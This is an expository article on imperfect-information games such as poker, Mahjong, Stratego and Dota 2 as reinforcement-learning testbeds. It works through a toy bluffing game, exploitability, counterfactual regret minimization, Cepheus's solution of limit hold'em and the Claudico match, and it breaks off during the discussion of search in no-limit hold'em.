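# Hidden-information games as tests of reinforcement learning: what poker, Mahjong, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Stratego measure that chess and Go do not

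## What changes when a game hides information

A game has hidden information, or imperfect information, when a player must act without knowing something another player knows, or without seeing a move another player makes at the same time. Poker is the standard example. Mahjong, the board wargame Stratego and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 also hide information, while in chess and Go both players see everything. Artificial intelligence researchers have used both kinds of games for decades to test programs that learn by trial and error. Hidden information changes what such a program has to learn, including what counts as a good move.

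In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a board game, the only reward may be +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The program adjusts its policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation a player can face. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a function from the history of a player's observations to a probability distribution over actions. In OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program they built, a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers computed that function.

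A learner also needs an opponent. In self-play, the program trains against itself or its earlier versions, so its opponent improves as it does and nobody has to supply records of expert games. Most of the games here are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. This makes self-play simpler to think about, because one number describes the result for both sides and neither can gain by cooperating.

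### Why researchers test learning systems on games

Games have exact rules and clear scores, so two laboratories can run the same test and agree on who won. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes board games as a controlled environment for comparing how people and machines develop and carry out strategies.

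Simulation is also fast, which matters a great deal for a method that may need millions of attempts. Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019) timed a million games between players choosing at random in *RLCard*, a software toolkit for card games. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, took 325 seconds on one process and 25 on sixteen. Mahjong took nearly 21 hours on one and under two hours on sixteen. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) wrote a Stratego simulator that runs millions of state updates per second. They spent a few thousand dollars to train a program strong enough to beat the game's most decorated player.

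Popular games also have many human players, rating systems and professionals, so researchers can rate a new program on an existing scale of skill. The Mahjong site Tenhou has more than 350,000 active users, according to *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the Mahjong program of that name. Dota 2 averaged between 500,000 and a million simultaneous players from 2013 to 2019.

Games come with a perfect simulator and an undisputed score, but few other problems do. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim of practical use to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Berner and colleagues call games "stepping stones" towards real-world problems. Games with hidden information may serve this purpose better than others, since financial markets, military conflict and negotiation all involve people who know different things.

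### States, information sets and equilibria

A very small poker game shows the main ideas. Two players each ante one chip. Player 1 is dealt an ace or a queen with equal probability, and player 2 always holds a king. Both players know this, but only player 1 sees which card was dealt. Player 1 then either checks or bets one more chip. After a check, the higher card wins the two antes. After a bet, player 2 can either fold and give up the antes or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins all four chips.

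A game state is the full situation in a game, including any hidden cards. An information set is the set of all game states that the player to act cannot tell apart. When player 2 faces a bet, player 1 may hold the ace or the queen, and these two possible states form a single information set. Player 1, who knows both cards, has two information sets with one state in each. Johanson (2013) points out in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* that a policy can depend only on the information set, because players cannot base their actions on what they do not know. Player 2 therefore cannot plan to call against the queen and fold against the ace. In chess, every information set contains exactly one game state.

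A best response is a policy that has the highest average payoff against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives player 1 the same average payoff, called the value of the game, v. An equilibrium policy guarantees player 1 an average of at least v against any opponent, and player 2 can likewise limit player 1 to an average of at most v.

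Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Write u(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses policy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂. Then

exploitability of π₁ = v − min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂)

exploitability of π₂ = max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂) − v

The opponent in these formulas knows the policy, meaning all its probabilities, but not the hidden cards. Adding the two lines for a given pair of policies makes v cancel:

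total exploitability = max over π₁′ of u(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of u(π₁, π₂′)

The total is zero exactly when the pair of policies is an equilibrium, so one can use it to measure how far a pair is from equilibrium without knowing the equilibrium or the game's value. But computing the total means finding the two best responses. Zha and colleagues note that this requires searching the whole game tree (the diagram of every possible sequence of play), which takes too much computation in most games that people play.

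### The bluffing game solved

The game above is an example of what Ferguson and Ferguson call Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*. Their formulas cover any ante, bet size and chance of a winning card, and with small numbers the game can be solved by hand.

With the ace, player 1 wins 1 chip by checking. Betting wins 1 if player 2 folds and 2 if player 2 calls, so betting is never worse and player 1 should always bet. Two unknowns remain: b, the probability that player 1 bets with the queen, and c, the probability that player 2 calls.

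With the queen, checking always loses 1. Betting wins 1 when player 2 folds and loses 2 when player 2 calls, for an average of (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c. The two options are equally good when 1 − 3c = −1, which gives c = 2/3. Player 1 would do best to bluff every time if player 2 called less often than that, and never to bluff if player 2 called more often.

When player 1 bets, player 2 loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against the queen and loses 2 against the ace. Player 1 bets all the aces and a fraction b of the queens, so queens make up b/(1 + b) of the bets, and calling earns 2(b − 1)/(1 + b) on average. That equals −1, the same as folding, when b = 1/3. Poker players can get the same answer from the pot odds. At b = 1/3, one bet in four is a bluff, and player 2 risks one chip to win the three in the pot, which breaks even at one win in four.

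Each player has chosen a frequency that leaves the other with nothing to gain from either option. Ferguson and Ferguson call this the indifference principle. To get the value, average player 1's result over the two cards:

u(b, c) = ½(1 + c) + ½[b(1 − 3c) − (1 − b)] = b + ½c(1 − 3b)

Setting b = 1/3 makes the last term zero, so player 1 earns 1/3 of a chip per hand on average, whatever player 2 does. Setting c = 2/3 gives the same average, whatever player 1 does with the queen. The game is therefore worth 1/3 of a chip per hand to player 1. This advantage comes entirely from player 2 not knowing player 1's card, because with the cards face up player 1 would win one chip with each ace and lose one with each queen, for an average of zero.

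Player 1 can no longer guarantee an average of 1/3 chip per hand with a simpler policy, such as always bluffing or never bluffing. If player 1 always bluffs, b = 1 and the payoff is 1 − c, so player 2's best response is to call every time, which reduces player 1's average to 0. If player 1 never bluffs, b = 0 and the payoff is c/2, so player 2's best response is to fold every time, and the average is again 0. Both policies have an exploitability of 1/3. If player 2 always folds, player 1 can win 1 chip per hand, an exploitability of 2/3. If player 2 always calls, player 1 can average 1/2 chip, an exploitability of 1/6.

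An equilibrium policy is hard to beat, but it does not necessarily win the most, because it does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. Against an opponent who always folds, player 1's equilibrium policy still earns 1/3, while constant bluffing would earn 1.

A program playing itself won't find these frequencies if each side keeps switching to its best response to what the other side did last. Player 1 bluffs constantly, player 2 learns to call constantly, player 1 stops bluffing, player 2 starts folding, and player 1 bluffs again. Billingham's *Bluffing and exploitation* describes the same cycle between two human players who slowly catch on to each other. In that version of the game, both players receive a random card from an ace, a king and a queen. The bluffing rate is still 1/3, but player 2 now calls with the king only 1/3 of the time, and the game is worth 1/18 of a chip. Player 1's bluffs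 with the queen are still called 2/3 of the time, because player 2 is equally likely to hold the king or the ace, and always calls with the ace.

Such circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are examples of intransitivity. Games without hidden information can be intransitive too. *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, a survey of game-playing programs by Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), marks every game it covers as intransitive, including Go. In Go, though, a perfect player could still choose one move for each position without becoming exploitable. In the bluffing game, any policy that plays the queen the same way every time can be exploited, so a learner limited to a single fixed plan can never find an unexploitable policy.

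### Why a chess position has a value and a poker hand does not

With perfect play from both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. In principle, a player could work out these values backwards from the end of the game and always pick a move that leads to the best one. A position's value does not depend on what the players might have done in other positions, or on how they reached this one, apart from details such as the right to castle, which can be counted as part of the position. According to Perolat and colleagues, deterministic choices that maximise value are enough in turn-taking two-player zero-sum games of full information, but this approach is unsound when information is hidden.

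The value of a bet with the queen shows how this goes wrong. Suppose player 1 bets the ace with probability a, where the solution above had a = 1. Player 2 should now call a bet when 3b is greater than a and fold when it is less. If player 1 never bets the ace, any bet must come from the queen, so player 2 always calls and the bluff loses 2 chips. If player 1 always bets the ace and bluffs with the queen less than a third of the time, player 2 always folds and the bluff wins 1 chip. The cards and chips are the same in both cases, but the value of the bet differs by three chips because of how player 1 would have played the ace, which player 1 does not hold.

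It also depends on how likely that other card was. By Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas, player 1 should bluff with a ninth of the queens if the ace comes only one time in four, and with a third, as found above, if it comes half the time. If the ace comes at least three times in four, player 1 should bet every hand and player 2 should fold.

Sokota and colleagues state that in hidden-information games, the value of a decision depends on how the players act afterwards, how they acted before, and how they would have acted with different hidden holdings, because all of this determines what an opponent can infer. This seriously complicates search for a program. A chess program can search forward from the position on the board, but a poker program that searches forward from its own hand leaves out the other hands it might have held, which the opponent is reasoning about. Yin and colleagues similarly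 observe that a player cannot solve one part of a hidden-information game in isolation from the rest.

Hidden information causes this, not luck. Rock-paper-scissors involves no luck, but the only safe policy is to choose at random because each player moves without seeing the other's move. In backgammon, which uses dice, both players see the whole board, so a position still has a value (an average over the rolls to come) and some move is still best.

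### The properties that come bundled with hidden information

A program that wins at poker or Dota 2 has handled more than hidden information. The games used as tests also differ in length, in the number of actions and players, in how much luck matters, and in whether players take turns, so comparing them requires some rules.

- In Texas hold'em each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones, with four rounds of betting. In the no-limit form a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. "Heads-up" means two players.
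- In Mahjong four players draw and discard tiles, racing to complete a hand of 14.
- In Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the enemy flag; a piece shows its type only when it fights.
- In Dota 2 two teams of five try to destroy a structure in each other's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

The table's numbers for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner et al., those for hold'em bets from Johanson, those for Mahjong from Li et al., and those for Stratego from Perolat et al. and Sokota et al.

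| Game | What a player cannot see | Players | Length | Choices at one decision | Luck | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Nothing | 2 | About 80 moves | About 35 | None | No |
| Go | Nothing | 2 | About 150 moves | About 250 | None | No |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | The opponent's two cards | 2 | At most four betting rounds per hand | Up to about 20,000 bet sizes | The deal | No |
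| Mahjong (Japanese rules) | Three opponents' hands and the undrawn tiles | 4 | 8 to 12 rounds | A discard from a 14-tile hand, or a claim on another player's discard | The deal and every draw | No |
| Stratego | The types of the opponent's 40 pieces | 2 | Often hundreds of moves | One move of one piece | None | No |
| Dota 2 | The map away from the team's own units and buildings | 10, in two teams | About 20,000 decisions | 8,000 to 80,000 | Some random effects | Yes |

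Length matters because the reward comes late. A Dota 2 match runs for about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per match. When the team loses, it is hard to tell which of those decisions was the mistake. Yin and colleagues classify Go as a long game alongside Dota 2, although their text says that board games involve far fewer decisions than real-time ones. That classification is hard to defend when Go has 150 moves and Dota 2 has 20,000 decisions. Rewards can also be rare in short games. Zha and colleagues found that random play in Mahjong produced one winning hand in every five hundred games, so an agent that starts by playing at random has very few wins to learn from.

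Raw action counts can be misleading. The 20,000 bet sizes in hold'em come from the Annual Computer Poker Competition's version, where each player starts with 20,000 dollars in chips and may bet any whole-dollar amount. Johanson doubts that a player gains much by distinguishing a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar one. Most of these bets are nearly interchangeable, unlike the 250 legal moves in a Go position.

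Adding a third player weakens the theory more than making the game longer does. In a two-player game with opposed interests, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game. With three or more players, each can follow an equilibrium policy and still do badly, because the others may be following a different equilibrium, or none. Players' motives also become less clear. Li and colleagues describe Mahjong players with a comfortable lead who deliberately let a low-ranked opponent win the last round to protect their own first place overall. In Dota 2 the two teams have opposed interests, so the game resembles the two-player case, but the five players on each side have to act together.

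Luck mostly makes skill harder to measure, since a weaker player sometimes wins and a tester needs more games to find out who is better. Hidden information produces some of the same noise, even without dice or shuffling. Strong play in Stratego requires a good deal of randomising, and Sokota and colleagues note that competent players therefore beat top players more often than they do in chess.

Real-time play requires fast decisions and also hides information. OpenAI Five made seven or eight decisions a second in Dota 2, while Perolat and colleagues describe Stratego as a test of slow and deliberate reasoning. When everyone moves at once, no player sees the others' current moves, so Dota 2 would be a hidden-information game even if the whole map were visible.

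### How much is hidden

Researchers usually measure how much a game hides by the average number of states in an information set. For heads-up hold'em, the average is about a thousand. Johanson counts 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets in the limit game, a ratio of 990. This is the number of two-card hands the opponent could hold once a player has seen seven of the 52 cards. Players have seen that many in the last betting round, where nearly all the information sets lie.

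Published figures for Mahjong differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues put the average at more than 10⁴⁸, and Zha and colleagues give 10⁴⁸. Yin and colleagues give 10¹⁵ for what they describe as the same quantity, without a derivation. A rough count supports the larger figure. Japanese Mahjong uses 136 tiles. A player holding 13 at the start cannot see the other 123, of which 39 are in the opponents' hands and 84 are in the wall, the stock of undealt tiles. There are about 10⁴⁹ ways to deal three 13-tile hands from 123 tiles if every tile counts as distinct, and somewhat fewer once the four identical copies of each tile are taken into account. Including the order of the wall would multiply this by about 10¹²⁶, so the figure of 10⁴⁸ must count only the opponents' hands. It is best read as a rough magnitude. *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025)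 gives the same 10⁴⁸ for a variant with 144 tiles, so its figure appears to be taken from earlier work rather than recalculated.

The discrepancy for Stratego is smaller and easier to explain. Sokota and colleagues count over 10³³ possible arrangements of one player's pieces. Perolat and colleagues write of 10⁶⁶ deployments for each player, but that is 10³³ squared, so it evidently counts both players' arrangements together. Players already know their own arrangement, so 10³³ is the number to compare with the roughly one thousand possible private hands in hold'em. The opponent also chooses this arrangement, whereas cards are dealt at random, and choosing it well is part of playing well.

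These numbers don't measure how the hidden information changes over time. *CFR-p* (2023), a paper on two-player Mahjong, points out that a hold'em player's private cards stay the same throughout a hand, while a Mahjong player's tiles change with every draw and discard. In Stratego, the hidden information mostly shrinks as fights reveal the pieces' identities.

The amount of information a game hides also does not determine the game's size. Limit and no-limit hold'em both hide the opponent's two cards, and both have 990 states per information set. But Johanson counts 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in the competition's no-limit game, about 10¹⁴⁷ times as many as in the limit game, and the whole increase comes from letting players choose the size of their bets. The increase matters for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for computing poker equilibria, because the time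 CFR needs grows with the number of information sets.

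## Poker as the successor to chess, and the solution of limit hold'em

In May 1997 the chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. Researchers had for decades expected brute-force search to succeed at chess, and some now wanted a game in which search would not be enough. A year later Billings, Papp and colleagues proposed poker in *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*. They listed six features that poker shares with work such as financial trading and business negotiation, and that chess has only in limited ways or not at all: hidden knowledge, several competing players, risk management, modelling opponents' habits, deception, and unreliable information, since the opponents deceive too.

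In 1995, Koller and Pfeffer argued in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that no variant of a chess program's search reproduces the reasoning of a poker player who considers what a raise reveals and what the opponent will infer from the reply. They also thought that programs needed randomised policies more than people do, because an opponent may get hold of the code or learn a program's habits by playing it for long enough. The earlier AI papers on imperfect-information games had not used randomised policies.

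Koller and Pfeffer's system, Gala, took a short description of a game and computed an equilibrium by linear programming, a standard method of optimising under constraints. Older methods listed every complete deterministic plan a player could follow, and that list grows exponentially. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ such plans. Gala used a newer representation that grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. But in 1997 Koller and Pfeffer wrote that "we are nowhere close to being able to solve huge games" like full-scale poker, and they doubted that anyone ever would.

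These two arguments for poker called for different programs. Koller and Pfeffer wanted a policy that no opponent could beat, while the Billings group, at the University of Alberta, wanted a program that studied its opponents. In *The challenge of poker* (2002), Billings, Davidson and colleagues call opponent modelling essential to high performance, and their program Poki built a statistical model of each opponent. Poki did well online against mostly weak players, but strong players exploited it easily, especially one against one. In *Poker* (2006), Kendall and Schaeffer still gave opponent modelling and large tables as reasons to prefer poker to chess and Go. They added that many hands end without anyone showing their cards, which leaves a learner with little data. By then, though, the Alberta group had turned to equilibrium programs for the two-player game, and those programs eventually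 solved it without modelling opponents.

### Shrinking the game

Linear programming could handle game trees of up to about a billion nodes, but two-player limit hold'em has about 10¹⁸. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues dealt with this limit through abstraction, which means solving a smaller game that resembles the real one and using its solution to play the real one. Their models had a size of about 10⁷, 100 billion times smaller than the full game.

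Most of the reduction in the game's size came from bucketing, which groups hands that a player can treat alike, so that the program works with the bucket instead of the actual cards. The Alberta group could handle six or seven buckets per player in each betting round. They sorted most hands by their chance of winning, but kept one bucket for weak hands with a good chance of improving, such as four cards to a flush. Most of the bluffs in the solution came from that bucket. They also reduced the betting options. Allowing three bets per round instead of four hardly changed the play, but allowing only two changed it radically. In no-limit poker, programs also merge similar bet sizes to make the game smaller.

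The bluffing game of the previous section shows how merging hands can hide a policy's exploitability. Suppose an abstraction puts player 1's ace and queen in the same bucket, so player 1 must bet both with the same probability p. If player 2 always calls, the aces win 2 chips as often as the queens lose 2, and player 1 averages zero whatever p is. Zero is the most that player 1 can guarantee in the merged game, so every value of p counts as equilibrium play, with an exploitability of zero. In the real game, player 1 could have guaranteed 1/3 of a chip per hand, so the same policy has an exploitability of 1/3. In larger games, an opponent can also use distinctions and bets that the abstraction left out, and the policy was computed without them. Billings and colleagues called their solutions "pseudo-optimal" because they had no guarantee that the solutions would be accurate or even reasonable.

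Programs of this kind had roughly reached the level of professionals by July 2007, when Alberta's Polaris played Phil Laak and Ali Eslami at limit hold'em. In each of the four sessions, Polaris played the same 500 deals against both professionals, with the hands swapped between the two matches to cancel out much of the luck. Polaris won one session, tied one and lost two. A stronger version narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008.

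*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the exploitability of the 2007 and 2008 versions of Polaris in the full game, which nobody could calculate at the time. A perfect opponent would have won 276 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb) from the 2007 version and 235 from the 2008 one. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The abstraction was not always the main source of exploitability. Two later Alberta programs used the same abstract game, but the one whose makers searched it for the policy least exploitable in *real* poker was exploitable for 37 mbb, compared with 106 for the other.

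### Counterfactual regret minimization

A program's policy tends to be better when it merges fewer game situations, so progress depended on solving larger games. Efficient linear programming needs memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which needs memory that grows only in proportion to that number.

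CFR starts from an arbitrary pair of policies, usually with equal probabilities everywhere, and improves them over many iterations. In each iteration t it goes through the information sets and gives every action a a counterfactual value:

v(I, a) = sum over the states h in I of [probability that chance and the opponent lead to h] × [player's average payoff after taking a at h]

Both players follow their current policies after action a. The value is counterfactual because the weights leave out the player's own earlier choices, as though the player had been trying to reach I. If the weights included those choices, a policy that never reached a situation would never learn how to play it.

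Write v(I) for the average of these values under the player's current probabilities. The regret for an action is the amount by which it would have beaten that average, and CFR keeps a running total:

R(I, a) = sum over iterations so far of [v(I, a) − v(I)]

Regret matching turns the totals into the next policy. With R⁺ for the larger of R and zero,

next probability of a at I = R⁺(I, a) / sum over all actions a′ of R⁺(I, a′)

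If no action has a positive total, all actions get equal probability. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so CFR can treat each set as a small, separate problem. They also proved that average regret after T iterations is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving that bound takes four times as many iterations.

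Low regret matters because of a short calculation. Let ū be player 1's average payoff over all T iterations, and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the two players' average policies. Player 1's average regret compares ū with what the best single policy would have earned against everything player 2 did. Facing each of player 2's policies in turn earns the same on average as facing π̄₂ throughout, so

player 1's average regret = max over π₁ of u(π₁, π̄₂) − ū

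player 2's average regret = ū − min over π₂ of u(π̄₁, π₂)

When we add the two lines, ū cancels and leaves the total exploitability of the average pair. If both regrets go to zero, the average policies therefore approach equilibrium. The calculation puts no limit on how exploitable the latest pair may be. It also needs one player's gain to equal the other's loss, so it does not carry over to games with three or more players. (In longer games, the average must weight each iteration's policy at I by the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead there.)

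### CFR on the bluffing game

In the bluffing game, b is the probability that player 1 bets with the queen, and c is the probability that player 2 calls with the king. To simplify the arithmetic, let player 1 always bet the ace, which is never a mistake. Player 1 holds the queen half the time, so the counterfactual value of betting it exceeds that of checking by ½(2 − 3c). When player 2 faces a bet, the ace has weight ½ and the queen has weight ½b, so the counterfactual value of calling exceeds that of folding by ½(3b − 1).

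In iteration 1, b and c are both 1/2. Betting the queen is worth 1/4 more than checking, and calling is worth 1/4 more than folding. Because the current policy already bets and calls half the time, the regret is +1/8 for betting and for calling, and −1/8 for checking and for folding. Only betting and calling have positive total regret, so in iteration 2 player 1 always bluffs and player 2 always calls.

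Checking would have been better for player 1 by 1/2, which raises the total for checking to 3/8. The total for betting stays at 1/8, so regret matching sets b to (1/8)/(1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4 in iteration 3. The total for folding has dropped to −9/8, so player 2 keeps calling, and by iteration 4 player 1 has stopped bluffing.

| Iteration | Bluffs (b) | Calls (c) | Average b | Average c | Total exploitability of the averages, in chips |
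|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.189 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.050 |

The policies never settle, and keep repeating the cycle of bluffing and calling described in the previous section. At iteration 100, player 1 never bluffs and player 2 never calls, and this pair of policies has a total exploitability of one chip. The average policies, however, approach the equilibrium frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3, though unevenly.

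For real poker, Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the cards into ten buckets per round. This produced an abstract game with 1.65 × 10¹² states, about a hundred times more than anyone had solved before. In each iteration, they dealt one random combination of buckets and updated only the states reachable with that combination. Two billion iterations took under 14 days on four processors. Within the abstract game, an opponent could win at most 2.2 mbb per hand on average against the resulting policy, but this result does not limit the policy's losses outside that game.

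### Cepheus

Solving limit hold'em without abstraction meant handling its 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ if hands that differ only by a swap of suits count as one. Even the smaller number was hundreds of times more than anyone had handled before. Oskari Tammelin, a Finnish software developer, described the algorithm CFR+ in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) and found that it converged more than ten times faster than CFR.

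CFR+ resets every negative regret total to zero after each iteration. The run above shows why this helps. By iteration 21, the total for folding the king had fallen to −5.8. From iteration 22, player 1 was bluffing less than a third of the time, which made folding the better reply. But player 2 kept calling every bet until iteration 34 while the total climbed back. With the reset, player 2 would have begun to fold at iteration 23. CFR+ also updates the players in turn instead of together, and gives later iterations more weight in the average (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021).

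In January 2015, Bowling, Tammelin and colleagues announced that they had used CFR+ to solve two-player limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus. The numbers CFR+ computed would have taken up 262 terabytes uncompressed, so they compressed them to under 11 terabytes and stored them on the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They ran 1,579 passes through the game, at about an hour each, in 68.5 days. The same work would have taken a single core 900 years.

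The final policy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, or 0.000986 big blinds, per game. Surprisingly, given the theory, it is the last policy rather than the average. The group had noticed that the current policies under CFR+ also tended towards zero exploitability, and they discarded the average after measuring both and finding it more exploitable. They didn't need a convergence theorem for the last policy because they could compute the best response to it in the full game and measure how much it lost.

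"Essentially solved" has a precise meaning here. Imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always choosing the best response to Cepheus. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so an edge has to exceed

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

before a lifetime of results would show it with 95% confidence. Cepheus is just under that line. By the same arithmetic, its perfect opponent would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but luck alone has a standard deviation of about 39,000, which leaves Cepheus a chance of roughly 6% of being in front after 70 years.

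Bowling and colleagues claim that the game is essentially *weakly* solved, meaning that the policy secures the value of the game from the opening deal. A stronger notion, used for chess-like games, requires a policy that secures the value of every legal position. They point out that this notion is not well defined in poker, where later positions have no single value of their own. They put the value of the whole game at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand for the dealer under equilibrium play.

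The bound on Cepheus's exploitability is a much stronger result than winning a match, because it covers every possible opponent, including ones who have studied its complete policy. A match tests a program against a few people for a few thousand hands, and the 2008 version of Polaris won one despite being over 200 times as exploitable as Cepheus. Cepheus is not designed to exploit weak players, but it still did well against people who tried it online. Among visitors who played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 mbb per hand from a weaker player.

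### Variants of CFR written by a language model

Researchers kept improving the update rule by hand. Brown and Sandholm, in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), showed that CFR+ does relatively poorly in games where some actions are very bad mistakes. Their variants give less weight to early iterations, and one of them beat CFR+ in every game they tested.

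In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. They started it from CFR+ and let it change how the algorithm totals regrets, turns them into a policy and averages the policies. They scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games, then tested the best one, VAD-CFR, on those games and fourteen others. Compared with seven algorithms designed by people, VAD-CFR reached the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three in all of them.

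Much of VAD-CFR's code was specific to the four training games. The researchers removed pieces one at a time and kept three ideas in a simpler version, WOP-CFR. It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average, and it cuts negative regret totals by a half to two-thirds at every step, a softer form of the reset in CFR+. It also chooses each policy as if the latest regrets were about to recur. WOP-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games. It typically left about 24% less exploitability than VAD-CFR on the games that neither had trained on, but about six times more on the training games.

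The evidence comes from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and neither algorithm has a proof of convergence. The researchers used small games so that they could compute exploitability exactly. None has more than 350,000 information sets, while limit hold'em has about 40 million times as many. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage holds in larger games, where a faster algorithm would matter most.

### Computing a policy and learning one

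CFR looks like reinforcement learning from a distance. A program plays itself, and actions that did better than average become more likely. But a reinforcement learner sees only one outcome at a time, and it need not know the rules that produced it. In each pass, the Cepheus computation went through the entire game tree, with both players' cards in view, and worked out exact averages over all the deals. It had no need to explore, and it never had to guess which of its decisions had lost a hand. (The 2007 version of CFR was slightly closer to learning from experience, because it sampled the deals.)

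Cepheus also did not have to generalise. It stored separate numbers for every information set, so what it computed for a pair of nines did not help it play a pair of eights. Earlier programs had generalised through the buckets, which people had designed. Deep-learning versions of CFR later used neural networks to generalise.

Limit hold'em therefore tested less than researchers in the 1990s had hoped poker would. Of the six features on the 1998 list, Cepheus dealt fully with hidden cards and deception, and its bluffs came from the regret calculations without anyone programming them. It faced one opponent instead of a full table and had no model of that opponent. The method also required a game small enough to write down in full, which ruled out no-limit hold'em.

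## No-limit hold'em and search under hidden information

When players can choose the size of their bets, two-player hold'em has more than 10¹⁶¹ information sets, which rules out a computation like the one behind Cepheus. The first match between a computer and professionals at this game took place at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. It lost by 92 mbb per hand, nearly twice the 50 that professionals aim to win. Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, a press release for the university and the casino, described the result as a statistical tie. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's makers, more reasonably calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans in *My Reflections on the First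 Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

Claudico relied on abstraction, like the limit programs before it. Its makers spent several months solving a smaller game on 961 processor cores. When an opponent bet an amount that the smaller game did not contain, Claudico treated the bet as one of the two nearest sizes, A or B, and chose between them at random. With all sizes written as fractions of the pot, it treated a bet x as A with probability

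f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

A bet of 100 into a pot of 500 gives x = 0.2. If the nearest sizes are a check (A = 0) and a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25), Claudico treats the bet as a check one time in six. These rounding errors add up during a hand. In one hand, Claudico had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but used a policy for a situation in which it had put in about 7,000. It then folded an ace and a four. Calling would have been profitable with a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico's hand had a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines. Ganzfried argues that a better rounding rule would not have removed the problem, because a game small enough to solve can include only a few bet sizes.

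In the last betting round, Claudico stopped using its stored policy and solved the rest of the hand during play. Polk later told Ganzfried that he considered this the strongest part of the program. But the method came with no guarantee and could in principle make the policy worse.

### Why chess-style search fails

A chess program searches several moves ahead from the current position, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works backwards to find the best move. Neither the starting position nor the value estimates carry over to games with hidden information, as the bluffing game shows. In that game, player 1 holds an ace or a queen and player 2 holds a king. At equilibrium, player 1 always bets with an ace and bets with a queen a third of the time, and player 2 calls two-thirds of the bets.

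Suppose player 2 faces a bet and solves only the part of the game that remains, assuming that player 1 bluffs with a third of the queens. One bet in four is then a bluff, so calling loses one chip on average, the same as folding. Every calling rate, including zero, therefore solves this part of the game. But if player 2 always folds, player 1 can bet every hand and win one chip per hand, instead of the average of 1/3 that equilibrium play allows. Player 2 can hold player 1 to that average only by calling exactly 2/3 of the time.

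The 2/3 comes from what player 1 could have done with the queen instead of betting, which was to check and lose one chip. If checking the queen lost half a chip, player 2 should call only half the time, even though the cards, the bet and everything after it would be the same. Brown and Sandholm (2017) make the same point in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a coin-guessing game, in which changing the payoff of an option that one player has already turned down reverses the odds at which the other player should guess heads.

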